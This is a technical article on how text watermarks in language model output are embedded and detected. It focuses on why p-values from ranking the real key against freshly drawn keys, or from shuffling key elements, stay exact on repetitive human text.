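# Permutation-based p-values for text watermark detection, and what they assume about human text

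## How text watermarks are made and tested

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of machine-written text. The company that runs a language model holds a secret key, which is a random value or a list of them, and uses it to steer the model's choice among words that would work about equally well, so readers don't notice the pattern. A detector with the same key measures how well a text fits it and commonly converts the result into a p-value, which is rarely small when the text is unrelated to the key. If the detector flags every text with a p-value of 1% or less, it should flag no more than 1% of unwatermarked texts. How well this limit holds for human writing depends on how the detector calculates the p-value and what it treats as random.

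### Who marks text, and under what rules

Google, an early user of text watermarks, marks the text of its Gemini assistant with a scheme called SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme and reports a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google has released the scheme as open source.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It obliges providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that others can detect and verify its origin, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) summary of the European Commission's guidelines. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* reports that, under the EU's Code of Practice, generated text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) should be marked. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which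 a language model generates text.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, responded with a statement, quoted by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that Claude models launched in the EU from that date will carry marks and that the marks apply worldwide. Anthropic's text watermark builds on SynthID-Text, according to a report in The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own scheme, textGrain, which its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents as a response to the Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU was to carry the mark within weeks, while customers using OpenAI's programming interface can switch it on anywhere. In OpenAI's tests, with a target false-positive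 rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones.

Few people outside these companies can run the detectors. OpenAI grants access case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations, and keeps the tool off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anthropic has promised to help third parties detect its marks. On 2 December, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that the large companies were still struggling to let people check texts. Scott Aaronson, who devised one of the first such watermarks while at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective tools for the public. Teachers and editors therefore usually cannot measure the false-positive rate on the texts they care about, and have to rely on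 the company's figures and the mathematics.

Someone who runs an open model is better placed, because they can hold the key themselves. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes a version of Aaronson's scheme for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The French developer Mistral published another variant on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* claims conservative p-values, meaning that false positives may be rarer than the p-values imply but not more common.

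### From a probability to a word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more entries. A sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. An ordinary sampler makes this draw using a random number, which it then discards. A watermarking sampler replaces that number with a pseudorandom one, which is computed from the secret key by a fixed calculation and looks random to anyone without the key.

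Mistral explains the idea with coins. Someone who generates heads and tails with a seeded program can reproduce the whole sequence later, but the tosses look fair to everyone else. A real coin would match a given run of 12 tosses with probability $2^{-12}$, about 1 in 4,000, so a match is good evidence that the tosses came from the program. A watermark detector looks for a similar match, but a looser one, because each word also depends on the model's probabilities. The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt. It recomputes the keyed numbers, scores each token by how well it fits them, and combines the scores, usually by adding them, into a single test statistic.

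*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes the simplest scheme. At each position, the sampler seeds a random number generator with the preceding token (and a secret key, if the provider wants to keep the rule private). The generator randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The sampler then adds a constant $\delta$ to each green token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the only two candidates are a green token and a red token with equal probability, $\delta = 2$ raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. A red token that starts at 99.9% stays above 99%.

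The token score is 1 for green and 0 for red. A writer who knows nothing of the lists lands on green with probability $\gamma$, so if the positions are independent, the number $G$ of green tokens among $T$ follows a binomial distribution, and

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

is roughly a standard normal variable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when $z$ exceeds 4, for which the normal curve gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. One of their watermarked samples has 28 green tokens out of 36, where chance predicts 9, and they put the probability of that at about $6 \times 10^{-14}$. The exact binomial figure is nearer $5 \times 10^{-11}$. Nobody would decide this case differently, but anyone who takes the exponent literally is out by a factor of several hundred.

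Unlike red-green lists, Aaronson's scheme, known as the Gumbel-max watermark, preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys. The key supplies a number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the sampler picks the token with the largest $\log(U_w)/P_w$, where $P_w$ is the model's probability for that token. For example, if three candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and keyed numbers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the ratios are −1.16, −0.35 and −12.0, so the sampler picks the second token. Over many random draws of the keyed numbers, each token is chosen as often as it would be by sampling directly from the model's probabilities. Researchers call a scheme with this property unbiased or distortion-free.

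For each token in the text, the detector looks up its keyed number, $U$. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 in text independent of the key and tends to be larger in watermarked text. When $U$ is uniform, Aaronson's score, $-\log(1-U)$, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of $n$ independent scores of this kind follows a gamma distribution, from which a detector can compute a p-value directly.

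A token carries more watermark signal when the model was less certain of it. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, calculated this for a related score, $-\log U$, which watermarking lowers. The score's mean is 1 under an unrelated key and $p$ under the right key, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. A token with a probability of 95% therefore lowers the expected score by only 0.05. In their samples, the average shift per token was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, an early open model, and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose text was correspondingly harder to detect.

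Kuditipudi and colleagues also proposed a scheme of their own, based on inverse transform sampling. The key supplies a random ordering of the vocabulary and a number $u$ between 0 and 1. The sampler lays the tokens end to end in that order along a line of length 1, gives each a stretch equal to its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains $u$. Larger values of $u$ therefore select tokens later in the ordering. The token score is the distance between $u$ and the token's rank, with the rank rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This distance is small in watermarked text. In text independent of the key, it behaves like the distance between two independent uniform numbers, which has a triangular distribution.

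In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues save computation by drawing a single ordering for the whole key, so a word that occurs ten times has the same rank each time. Each score still has the right distribution on its own, but the scores are no longer independent. A formula that multiplies or adds them as if they were independent can therefore give incorrect results.

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The sampler draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The key determines $m$ functions, one for each round, that assign a 0 or a 1 to every token. In the first round, a candidate with a 1 under the first function beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The winners are then paired and compared using the second function, and this repeats until one token remains. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used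 30 rounds, which would require about a billion draws per token, so they calculated directly from the probabilities instead.

The token score is the average of the token's $m$ bits. If the bits are fair, they average one half in text independent of the key. The winner of a first-round match between two different tokens has a 1 three times in four, because it has a 0 only when both tokens do. If all the candidates are the same token, the tournament can't affect which token is chosen, so it adds no watermark.

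OpenAI's textGrain addresses a side effect of Gumbel-max, which allows only one next token once the key and context are fixed, so identical prompts tend to produce identical answers. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain technical report, gave an example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In his example, a model is evenly split between "warm" and "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over keys is still 50%, and both words remain possible under any single key. A budget limits how much of the model's entropy, its freedom of choice, the key may use up.

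textGrain's detector groups tokens into blocks, converts the keyed number for the observed token's block into a value $Y$ that is uniform under independence, and sums $-\log(1-Y)$ (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*). Unwatermarked text therefore has the same score distribution as under Gumbel-max. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that textGrain, in its basic setting, becomes undetectable with lighter editing than Gumbel-max does. They attribute this loss of detectability to textGrain's particular construction, because they could build another scheme that preserves as much randomness and stays detectable where textGrain does not.

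| Scheme | Token score | Distribution when text is independent of the key | Mean | Variance | Watermarked text scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green lists | 1 if green, 0 if red | 1 with probability γ | γ | γ(1−γ) | higher |
| Gumbel-max | −log(1−U) | exponential | 1 | 1 | higher |
| Inverse transform | distance between u and rescaled rank | approximately triangular | 1/3 | 1/18 | lower |
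| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds, fair bits | average of 30 bits | binomial count divided by 30 | 1/2 | 1/120 | higher |
| textGrain | −log(1−Y) | exponential | 1 | 1 | higher |

### Position keys and context-hashed keys

The sampler and detector must use the same keyed numbers for each token. Kuditipudi and colleagues use position keys. Their key is a long list of random elements, and successive tokens use successive elements. The sampler starts at a random place in the list so that one prompt can yield different texts. The detector is not given this starting place, so it tries every alignment of the text with the list and keeps the best. Most of their experiments use a list of 256 elements. A longer list lets the provider generate more text before reusing any elements, but makes the test slower and slightly weaker.

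Red-green lists, Aaronson's version of Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text use context-hashed keys. A hash function scrambles the secret key and the last few tokens, called the context, into random-looking numbers for the next position. The context is one token long in the basic red-green scheme and four in the SynthID-Text experiments. The detector can start anywhere in a text without a search, and the key never runs out. But replacing one token affects its own score and the score of every position whose context included it, which is up to five scores with a four-token context.

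Under context hashing, the text itself determines the keyed numbers, which is what matters most for the p-value. When a context recurs, its numbers are the same, and if the same token follows, it gets the same score. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed the effect on generation by asking Alpaca-7B for lists while using a watermark with a one-token context. A comma or line break before each item led to the same choice every time, and the lists degenerated into repetition. Human text repeats too, and Cai and colleagues give the example of "All's well! All's well!" in *Moby-Dick*. Every such repeat undermines the independence that the binomial and gamma formulas need.

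### The terms of the test

The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the text is statistically independent of the key. Text can meet this condition without being written by a human, for example if it comes from another company's model. An email that a person wrote and Claude proofread may not meet it, because Claude's watermark also marks text that the model only corrected, as *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out.

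A p-value is a number that falls at or below any level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ when the null hypothesis holds. The false-positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that a detector flags as watermarked. Neither is the probability that a flagged text is unwatermarked. Suppose 10,000 essays include 100 watermarked ones, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 80 essays correctly and 99 incorrectly, so more than half of the flagged essays are unwatermarked, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%.

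P-values computed from a formula assume that token scores are independent. A p-value computed from a ranking needs only a weaker property, exchangeability. Random items are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. If three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3 are shuffled and laid in a row, all six orders are equally likely, so the cards are exchangeable. They are not independent, since a 3 in first place rules out a 3 in second, but the first card is still the highest with probability exactly one third.

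Suppose we score one text under the real key and under 99 freshly drawn keys. If the text is independent of the real key, the 100 scores are exchangeable, so the real key has a 1% chance of giving the highest score, ignoring ties. Watermarking tends to raise the text's score under the real key, and with a strong watermark that score is nearly always the highest.

### What varies when a probability is quoted

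A claim that something happens "with probability 1%" is incomplete unless it specifies what varies from one trial to the next. The provider's key could be redrawn each time while the essay stays fixed, or the key could stay fixed while human-written essays are picked at random from some population. Some detectors also make their own random draws, such as drawing comparison keys, so the same essay under the same key gets a slightly different p-value on each run. Taking more of these draws reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation due to the choice of key or text.

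Kuditipudi and colleagues used more than one of these meanings in the same paper, and said so. Their method as designed compares the real key with fresh keys. To save computation in the main experiments, they instead compared each text's statistic with those of 5,000 original passages from a web-text collection. The resulting p-value is for a different null hypothesis, that the text is itself an original passage from that collection, and it depends on which passages the collection holds.

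The distributions in the table above all come from drawing the key at random. A token's Gumbel-max score has an exponential distribution because the keyed number is random, whatever the token is and whoever wrote it, so this result requires no assumptions about how people write. But a provider may draw a key once and keep it for years. In a red-green scheme with a one-token context and half the vocabulary green, "the" after "of" is green under half of all possible keys. Under the one key in use, it is either green in every essay submitted or red in every essay submitted.

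## Ranking the real key among freshly drawn keys

A provider knows exactly how it draws its key, but nobody has an equally exact description of how people write. Kuditipudi and colleagues built a detector that ranks the real key among freshly drawn ones, so it relies only on how the key is drawn.

### The detector line by line

The detector needs the text, the real key, a test statistic and a way to draw new keys from the distribution that produced the real one. The user also chooses $T$, the number of new keys. The detector then works as follows:

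1. It scores the text under the real key. Call this score $S_0$.
2. It draws a fresh key.
3. It scores the same text, unchanged, under the fresh key with the same statistic.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has $T$ fresh scores, $S_1, \dots, S_T$.
5. It counts the fresh scores that are at least as high as $S_0$ and reports

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : S_t \ge S_0\}}{T + 1}.$$

Kuditipudi and colleagues' statistic is a cost that is low for watermarked text, so they count the scores from fresh keys that are at or below the real key's score.

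Suppose a detector tests a 200-token essay for a Gumbel-max watermark, using $T = 999$ fresh keys. Under an unrelated key, the essay's score averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 14, if no context-token pair repeats. The real key gives 236, and 6 of the fresh keys give 236 or more. The real key therefore ranks seventh out of 1,000, and the p-value is $(1 + 6)/1000 = 0.007$. With a 1% cutoff, the detector flags the essay, as it would for any rank from first to tenth. If no fresh key had reached 236, the p-value would have been 0.001, the lowest that 999 fresh keys allow.

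The 1 in the numerator counts the real key itself, and leaving it out makes the test invalid. With 100 fresh keys and a 1% cutoff, the plain fraction of fresh keys that score at least as high as the real key is 1% or less whenever the real key ranks first or second out of 101, which happens by chance almost 2% of the time. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that the error grows at stricter cutoffs, because the plain fraction can be exactly zero. With 100 fresh keys, it is zero for about one in 101 unwatermarked texts, and the test flags those texts however small the cutoff.

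### Why the false-positive rate is exact

The real key is $K_0$, the fresh keys are $K_1, \dots, K_T$, and the text is $Y$. Under the null hypothesis, $Y$ is independent of $K_0$.

Now fix the text at some particular $y$. Since the text carries no information about $K_0$, the real key still has its original distribution. The detector draws the fresh keys from that same distribution without regard to the text or the real key. Given the text, then, the $T + 1$ keys are independent draws from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable. Each score comes from applying the same fixed function to one of the keys, so the scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the real key is equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to $T + 1$. The p-value is the rank divided by $T + 1$, which gives

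$$P(\hat p \le \alpha \mid Y = y) = \frac{\lfloor (T+1)\alpha \rfloor}{T+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. This holds for every $y$, so it also holds on average over any mixture of texts. Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, state the formula as the first half of a theorem about the test. With $T = 999$ and a cutoff of 1%, the false-positive rate is exactly 1%. With a cutoff of 1.25% it is 1.2%, because the real key can't hold half a rank.

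The proof shows that, for any text, at most a share $\alpha$ of possible keys would lead the detector to flag it. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, call this pointwise validity. The guarantee applies to randomly drawn keys, so it doesn't limit the false-positive rate of one key that a provider keeps for years.

The argument does not depend on a model of human language. The text is fixed, and the detector scores the same words in the same order under the real key and each fresh key. Legal contracts, sonnets and Python code differ greatly in repetition and predictability, but these differences do not make the real key more likely than a fresh one to produce a high score.

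On repetitive text, the key-resampling test can give a very different p-value from the usual formula. Suppose someone types a single word 401 times, and the provider uses a red-green scheme with a one-token context and half the vocabulary green. All 400 scored positions contain the same context and the same token, so the text is entirely green under half of all keys and entirely red under the other half. In the green case, the formula gives $z = 20$ and a p-value of almost zero, so its false-positive rate for this text is 50%. In the key-resampling test, about half of the fresh keys also make the text entirely green, so the p-value is near 0.5.

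The proof also works for any test statistic, so when Kuditipudi and colleagues compared their watermark with red-green lists, they could use the approximate p-value from the red-green formula as the statistic and rank it among the values from other keys. The ranking controlled the error rate, so the formula didn't have to be right. Similarly, using one vocabulary ordering for a whole key creates dependence that undermines their theorems about power (the chance of detecting watermarked text), but the p-values stay valid.

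This freedom allows elaborate statistics. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) uses one for Gumbel-max that weights each token by $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is an estimate of the probability the model gave it. A token with $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 9, and one with $p = 0.95$ gets about 0.05. The detector has to estimate these probabilities because it usually doesn't have the prompt. Bad estimates make the watermark harder to find, but they can't raise the false-positive rate, because the same weights apply under every key.

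The one restriction is that the statistic must treat the real key exactly as it treats the others. If an analyst tries five versions of a statistic and keeps the one that makes the real key look best, they must also pick the best of the five separately for each comparison key, because otherwise only the real key gets five chances.

### Tied scores

Counts of green tokens are whole numbers, so several keys will often give the same count. If a fresh key's count equals the real key's, the detector raises the p-value just as it would for a higher count. This keeps the test valid but makes it conservative, so the false-positive rate can be below the cutoff.

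Suppose that 5 of 999 fresh keys score better than the real key and 12 tie with it. The reported p-value is $(1 + 17)/1000 = 0.018$, which is too high for a 1% cutoff. Kuditipudi and colleagues mention breaking ties at random instead. The real key would then be equally likely to rank anywhere from sixth to eighteenth, and the detector would flag the text with probability 5/13. This makes the false-positive rate exact, but Hemerik and Goeman point out that it also makes the result less reproducible. For an accusation against a student, a slightly conservative test seems clearly better than one that could flag an essay on one run and clear it on the next.

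A detector must not ignore ties. In the example of the single repeated word, half of all keys make the text entirely green, and no other key can give it a higher score. Under any of those keys, a detector that counted only strictly higher scores would report a p-value of $1/1000$, repeating the formula's mistake.

### What the proof takes for granted

The fresh keys have to come from the procedure that produced the real key, a condition that providers and researchers can break with good intentions. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a selection step meant to keep formula p-values accurate. For each configuration, the researchers tried 50 candidate keys on 100 unwatermarked texts and kept the key whose p-values came closest to a uniform distribution. If a detector ranked a key selected this way among keys drawn without selection, the exact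 guarantee would no longer hold. For texts like the 100 in the trial, the error would probably mean fewer false positives, since the selection removes keys that give such texts high scores, but there is no such assurance for other kinds of writing. Selecting each fresh key the same way, from its own 50 candidates, would fix the problem but multiply the work.

The text also has to be independent of the real key. For human writing, the usual justification is that the key is secret. *AutoMark* (2026), a paper on automated searches for better watermarks, assumes that people write without knowing the private key and that their texts are therefore independent of it. This assumption is reasonable for a person working alone, but it can fail once they paste in or edit watermarked text.

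Independence can fail in less obvious ways when testing a model. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, use a watermark to find out whether a model was trained on someone's documents. The owner paraphrases the documents with a watermarking model before releasing them, then checks whether a suspect model's next-token predictions fit the key. In early trials the formula's independence assumptions failed even after careful removal of duplicates, so the researchers ranked the owner's key among fresh ones instead. They say this gives a valid p-value "under no additional assumptions", which seems too strong, because the model makes its predictions in response to passages that already carry the real key's pattern. A model that never saw the documents in training could still copy some of that pattern from its prompt. Their own check is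 reassuring on average, since p-values from models trained on clean data were close to uniform when pooled over many keys.

Under context hashing, a formula p-value is correct only if the keyed numbers behave like truly random ones. The ranking doesn't require this, as long as the fresh keys go through the same hash function as the real key. A weak hash then distorts all $T + 1$ scores in the same way and gives the real key no advantage. But if the detector saves time by simulating the fresh scores with a different random number generator, any difference between the hash and that generator becomes a difference between the real and fresh scores. The keys also have to be random, so a provider whose key is a memorable phrase can't treat it as one draw among 1,000 random strings.

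### A randomization test under another name

Kuditipudi and colleagues call their procedure a permutation test, although it doesn't permute anything. In *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, Hemerik and Goeman (2019) argue that statisticians should distinguish permutation tests from randomization tests, because the proofs for the two kinds of test rest on different facts.

A permutation test gets its randomness from sampling. Hemerik and Goeman illustrate this with an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who imagined measuring the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. If the two populations have the same distribution of heights, and the men are random samples from them, all 200 heights are exchangeable. The test reshuffles the heights between the two groups many times to see whether the real difference in averages is unusually large.

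The proof needs both the sampling assumption and a set of shuffles that forms a group in the algebraic sense. This means the set includes leaving everything in place, the reverse of every shuffle, and the result of doing any two in succession. Some researchers used only "balanced" shuffles, which swap exactly half of each sample. Those shuffles don't form a group, and tests that use them tend to give far too many false positives.

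A randomization test gets its randomness from the experimenter. In Fisher's best-known example, a lady said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of naming all four correctly is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. This is true even if she always gives the same pattern, because Fisher chose the order without reference to her habits.

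In a watermark test, the key corresponds to the order of the cups and the text to the lady's answer. Writers have much stronger habits than someone guessing about tea, but those habits don't help them match a key someone else drew at random. Hemerik and Goeman's proof fixes the lady's answer and treats only the order as random, just as the proof above fixes the text. It needs no group structure and no model of how she answers, but the comparison set must match the actual draw. If Fisher had ruled out one of the 70 orders beforehand, the test would have to use only the other 69.

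An analyst can check all 70 orders. A watermark usually has far too many possible keys to check, so the detector samples them, which makes the procedure also a Monte Carlo test. According to Hemerik and Goeman's earlier paper, the analyst in such a test ranks an observed statistic among independent draws from its null distribution. In watermark detection, the draws are independent once the text is fixed.

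Sometimes the p-value can be calculated over every possible key, without sampling. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a mark for training data whose secret key is a set of word pairs. The detector looks for pairs whose correlation in a suspect model's output has shifted from its value in the original data, and compares the key's pairs with the rest. If the model is independent of the key, the number of shifted pairs in the key follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn. The formula for this p-value describes the random choice of key, and its proof does not require word pairs or samples of text to be independent.

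### Searching for the best alignment

With Kuditipudi and colleagues' position keys, the detector has to search for the right alignment because the user may have cropped the text. It chooses a block length $k$ and compares every run of $k$ consecutive tokens with every run of $k$ consecutive key elements, wrapping around at the end of the key. The statistic is the lowest alignment cost among these comparisons, so one surviving block of watermarked text can reveal the watermark in a much longer document.

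In the main experiments, the block was as long as the text and the key had 256 elements, so the statistic was the best of 256 alignments. Even for human text, the best of 256 alignments scores better than a typical one. A formula for the p-value would need to correct for this search, but the ranking needs no correction because the detector also searches 256 alignments for each fresh key.

Deleting a single token disrupts this simple comparison because it shifts every later token one place against the key. The researchers' stronger variant borrows from edit distance, which counts the insertions and deletions that turn one string into another. At each step, the algorithm can match the next token with the next key element and score the pair as before, or skip either one and add a penalty. After a deletion, it can skip one key element and realign the rest of the text. For their version of Gumbel-max,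 the researchers set the penalty to zero. A low penalty gives every unrelated key more ways to fit the text, which weakens the test when the key is long, but the p-value remains valid.

### How much text the test needs

The theorem that Li and colleagues proved in 2024 has a second half, about power, and this half does depend on the text. For unedited output from Gumbel-max or inverse transform sampling, the probability of detection approaches 1 as the text and the number of fresh keys grow, provided that

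$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n (1 - p_i) \to \infty,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. If $1 - p_i$ averages 0.28, the expression equals 2.8 at 100 tokens and 28 at 10,000, so the condition holds. If a model recites a standard licence and is nearly certain of every word, the expression may stay close to zero however long the text is. Predictable text can therefore cause missed watermarks, even though it can't cause extra false positives.

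Kuditipudi and colleagues give a bound for texts of a definite length. Take an unedited Gumbel-max text of $m$ tokens, a key of $n$ elements and an average $a$ of $1 - p_i$. The chance that a given fresh key fits the text at least as well as the real one is at most

$$2n \exp\left(-\min\{ma^2/8,\; ma/4\}\right).$$

With $n = 256$ and $a = 0.67$, the measured average for OPT-1.3B, the bound falls to 1% at a little under 200 tokens. The corresponding bound for inverse transform sampling falls to 1% at about 7,000 tokens. Both bounds proved very pessimistic in the experiments.

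For those experiments, the researchers had two small open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, continue news articles, and they reported the median p-value over 500 watermarked texts. With the edit-distance version of Gumbel-max, the median was at or below 0.01 for 35-token passages, even after random substitutions, insertions or deletions had corrupted 40–50% of the tokens. A median of 0.01 means a detector with a 1% cutoff catches about half of the texts. Inverse transform sampling needed two to three times as many tokens as Gumbel-max. Lengthening the key from 64 to 4,096 elements reduced detection power, but only 4 to 8 extra tokens restored it for Gumbel-max, and 10 to 20 for inverse transform sampling.

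Machine translation damaged the watermark more than random edits did. After a round trip through French, both versions of Gumbel-max still detected the watermark in many passages, apparently because whole phrases survived. After a round trip through Russian, only the edit-distance version reliably gave p-values below 0.05. These results date from 2023, and the models were small even then, so they are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

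They also come from the researchers' shortcut of comparing each text with 5,000 other passages, not from the detector described above. Each passage had its own fresh key, so both the text and the key changed from one comparison score to the next. This is adequate for measuring power on ordinary news articles, but the guarantee no longer holds for every text, because a page with one word typed 401 times would again look extraordinary beside normal prose.

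The original detector, with 500 fresh keys per text, appeared only in a case study of Alpaca-7B. The researchers gave the model 200 instructions and limited each answer to 200 tokens. The median answer was about 100 tokens long, and around 25% of the answers had p-values of 0.01 or less. P-values came close to zero once the sum of $1 - p_i$ over an answer exceeded about 60. At Alpaca's average of 0.28 per token, that takes about 214 tokens, which is over the 200-token limit.

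### Wrong keys for agents' actions

The same test works beyond text. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, watermark the actions of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools or acting in an environment. Outsiders can often see only the actions, so a watermark in the agent's wording would be of little use. A hash of the secret key and the agent's last three actions selects a small set of favoured next actions, usually three. The scheme makes eight such selections at each step and raises the probability of actions that appear in many of them. The detector counts how often a recorded action belongs to a set favoured at that step.

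An and colleagues considered a z-test on this count but rejected it because the hits are not independent. They give three reasons for the dependence: each action depends on earlier ones, overlapping windows share actions, and a sequence that recurs leads to the same favoured sets each time. The last reason is the strongest, because when the record is fixed and the key is random, the paper's model of the hash function gives different sequences of three actions independent sets, even if the sequences overlap. Repetition alone is still enough to rule out the z-test, since an agent may repeat the same few steps dozens of times.

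Their solution, random-key calibration, rescores the same record under 1,000 wrong keys and calculates the p-value from the real key's rank. The record contains the same repetition under a wrong key, so the comparison scores vary as much as they should. The same reasoning covers incomplete logs. If someone has deleted actions, the detector scores the shortened record under every key, so the deletions can't create a watermark, though they may hide one.

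The experiments covered three small models on three tasks: using software tools, acting in a simulated household and posting on a simulated version of Reddit. Watermarked agents had a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 wrong keys, in eight of the nine model-task combinations. In the ninth, Qwen3-4B on the Reddit simulation, the p-value was 0.010. For unwatermarked agents, the nine p-values ranged from 0.416 to 0.830. Nine values are far too few to check a 1% false-positive rate, so the support for that rate comes from the proof.

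## Shuffling key positions, words or token scores

A detector can also produce comparison scores without drawing new keys, by reordering something in the text or key it already has. This is a permutation test in the strict sense, and it is exact only if the reordered items are exchangeable when the text is independent of the key. Only some of the items a detector might shuffle meet this condition, as the six-token text "the dog saw the dog run" can illustrate.

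### Reordering the elements of a position key

With position keys, each token has its own key element. In a Gumbel-max watermark, that element is a table with a random number for every word in the vocabulary. If $s_i(w)$ is the score that word $w$ gets from element $i$, the text scores

$$S = s_1(\text{the}) + s_2(\text{dog}) + s_3(\text{saw}) + s_4(\text{the}) + s_5(\text{dog}) + s_6(\text{run}).$$

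The provider drew the six tables independently from one distribution, and if the text is independent of the key, this remains true once the words are known. *Permute-and-Flip* (2024), a paper on a related watermark, likewise uses the premise that the keyed numbers are still uniform once the text is fixed, including those for the words that occur. The tables are therefore exchangeable, and all 720 orders were equally likely. The detector can score the text under every order, or a random sample of them, and rank the real order's score among the results. Because the words stay in place, the false-positive guarantee holds for every text, as it does with fresh keys.

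This shuffle doesn't require anyone to know how the provider drew the numbers. If a faulty generator made them cluster around one half, the reordered key would contain the same faulty numbers, and the test would still be exact as long as the draws were independent. The test can also be exact when the key's elements depend on each other. For example, when Kuditipudi and colleagues use one vocabulary ordering for the whole key, a detector can keep that ordering and shuffle only the positions' numbers $u_i$.

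The drawback is lower power on repetitive text. Exchanging elements 1 and 4 doesn't change $S$, because both are paired with "the", and the same is true of elements 2 and 5. At least four of the 720 orders, including the real one, therefore give the same $S$, so the p-value can't fall below 4/720. With six different words, it could be as low as 1/720. If the text were "the" six times, every order would give the same $S$ and the p-value would be 1, even for watermarked text.

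A search over alignments adds more ties. If it covers every rotation of the key, as in the alignment score of *Mark My Words* (2023), an evaluation of watermarking schemes, then rotating the six elements can't change the result, so at least six orders tie. With hundreds of elements, there are so many orders that these ties hardly matter. Shuffling still loses a little contrast, because an element sometimes moves to another copy of the word it originally selected and keeps its watermark signal. If word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times among $n$ tokens, this happens at $\sum_w n_w^2/n$ positions on average, counting elements that stay put. That is about 1.7 of the 6 positions here, but only 1 of 200 in a passage of 200 different words.

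### Swapping random values between contexts

Now suppose the same text meets a context-hashed Gumbel-max key with a one-token context. The first token has no context, so the detector scores the other five. Writing $s_c(w)$ for the score of word $w$ after context $c$,

$$S = 2s_{\text{the}}(\text{dog}) + s_{\text{dog}}(\text{saw}) + s_{\text{saw}}(\text{the}) + s_{\text{dog}}(\text{run}).$$

There are five scored positions but only three tables, one each for "the", "dog" and "saw". "The" followed by "dog" is a repeated pair, a context and next token that occur together more than once, so its score counts twice. Each Gumbel-max score has variance 1 in unrelated text. The doubled score contributes 4 and the other three contribute 1 each, so $S$ has variance 7 instead of the 5 it would have if all five scores were independent.

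If the hash function behaves like a random one, the three tables are independent draws and the detector may exchange them whole. For example, it can use the table for "saw" wherever the context is "the", and the reverse:

$$S' = 2s_{\text{saw}}(\text{dog}) + s_{\text{dog}}(\text{saw}) + s_{\text{the}}(\text{the}) + s_{\text{dog}}(\text{run}).$$

$S'$ also contains a doubled score and has variance 7. The same is true of all six ways to assign the tables, so ranking the real assignment among them is exact.

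The test goes wrong if the detector treats the five positions as though each had its own table and shuffles those tables among the five tokens. The tables for "the" and "dog" each appear twice, so the two occurrences of the token "dog" receive the same table only one time in five. Otherwise no score repeats. The shuffled sums therefore have an average variance of 5.4, while the real sum has a variance of 7. The real sum will stand out from them too often, even in text unrelated to the key.

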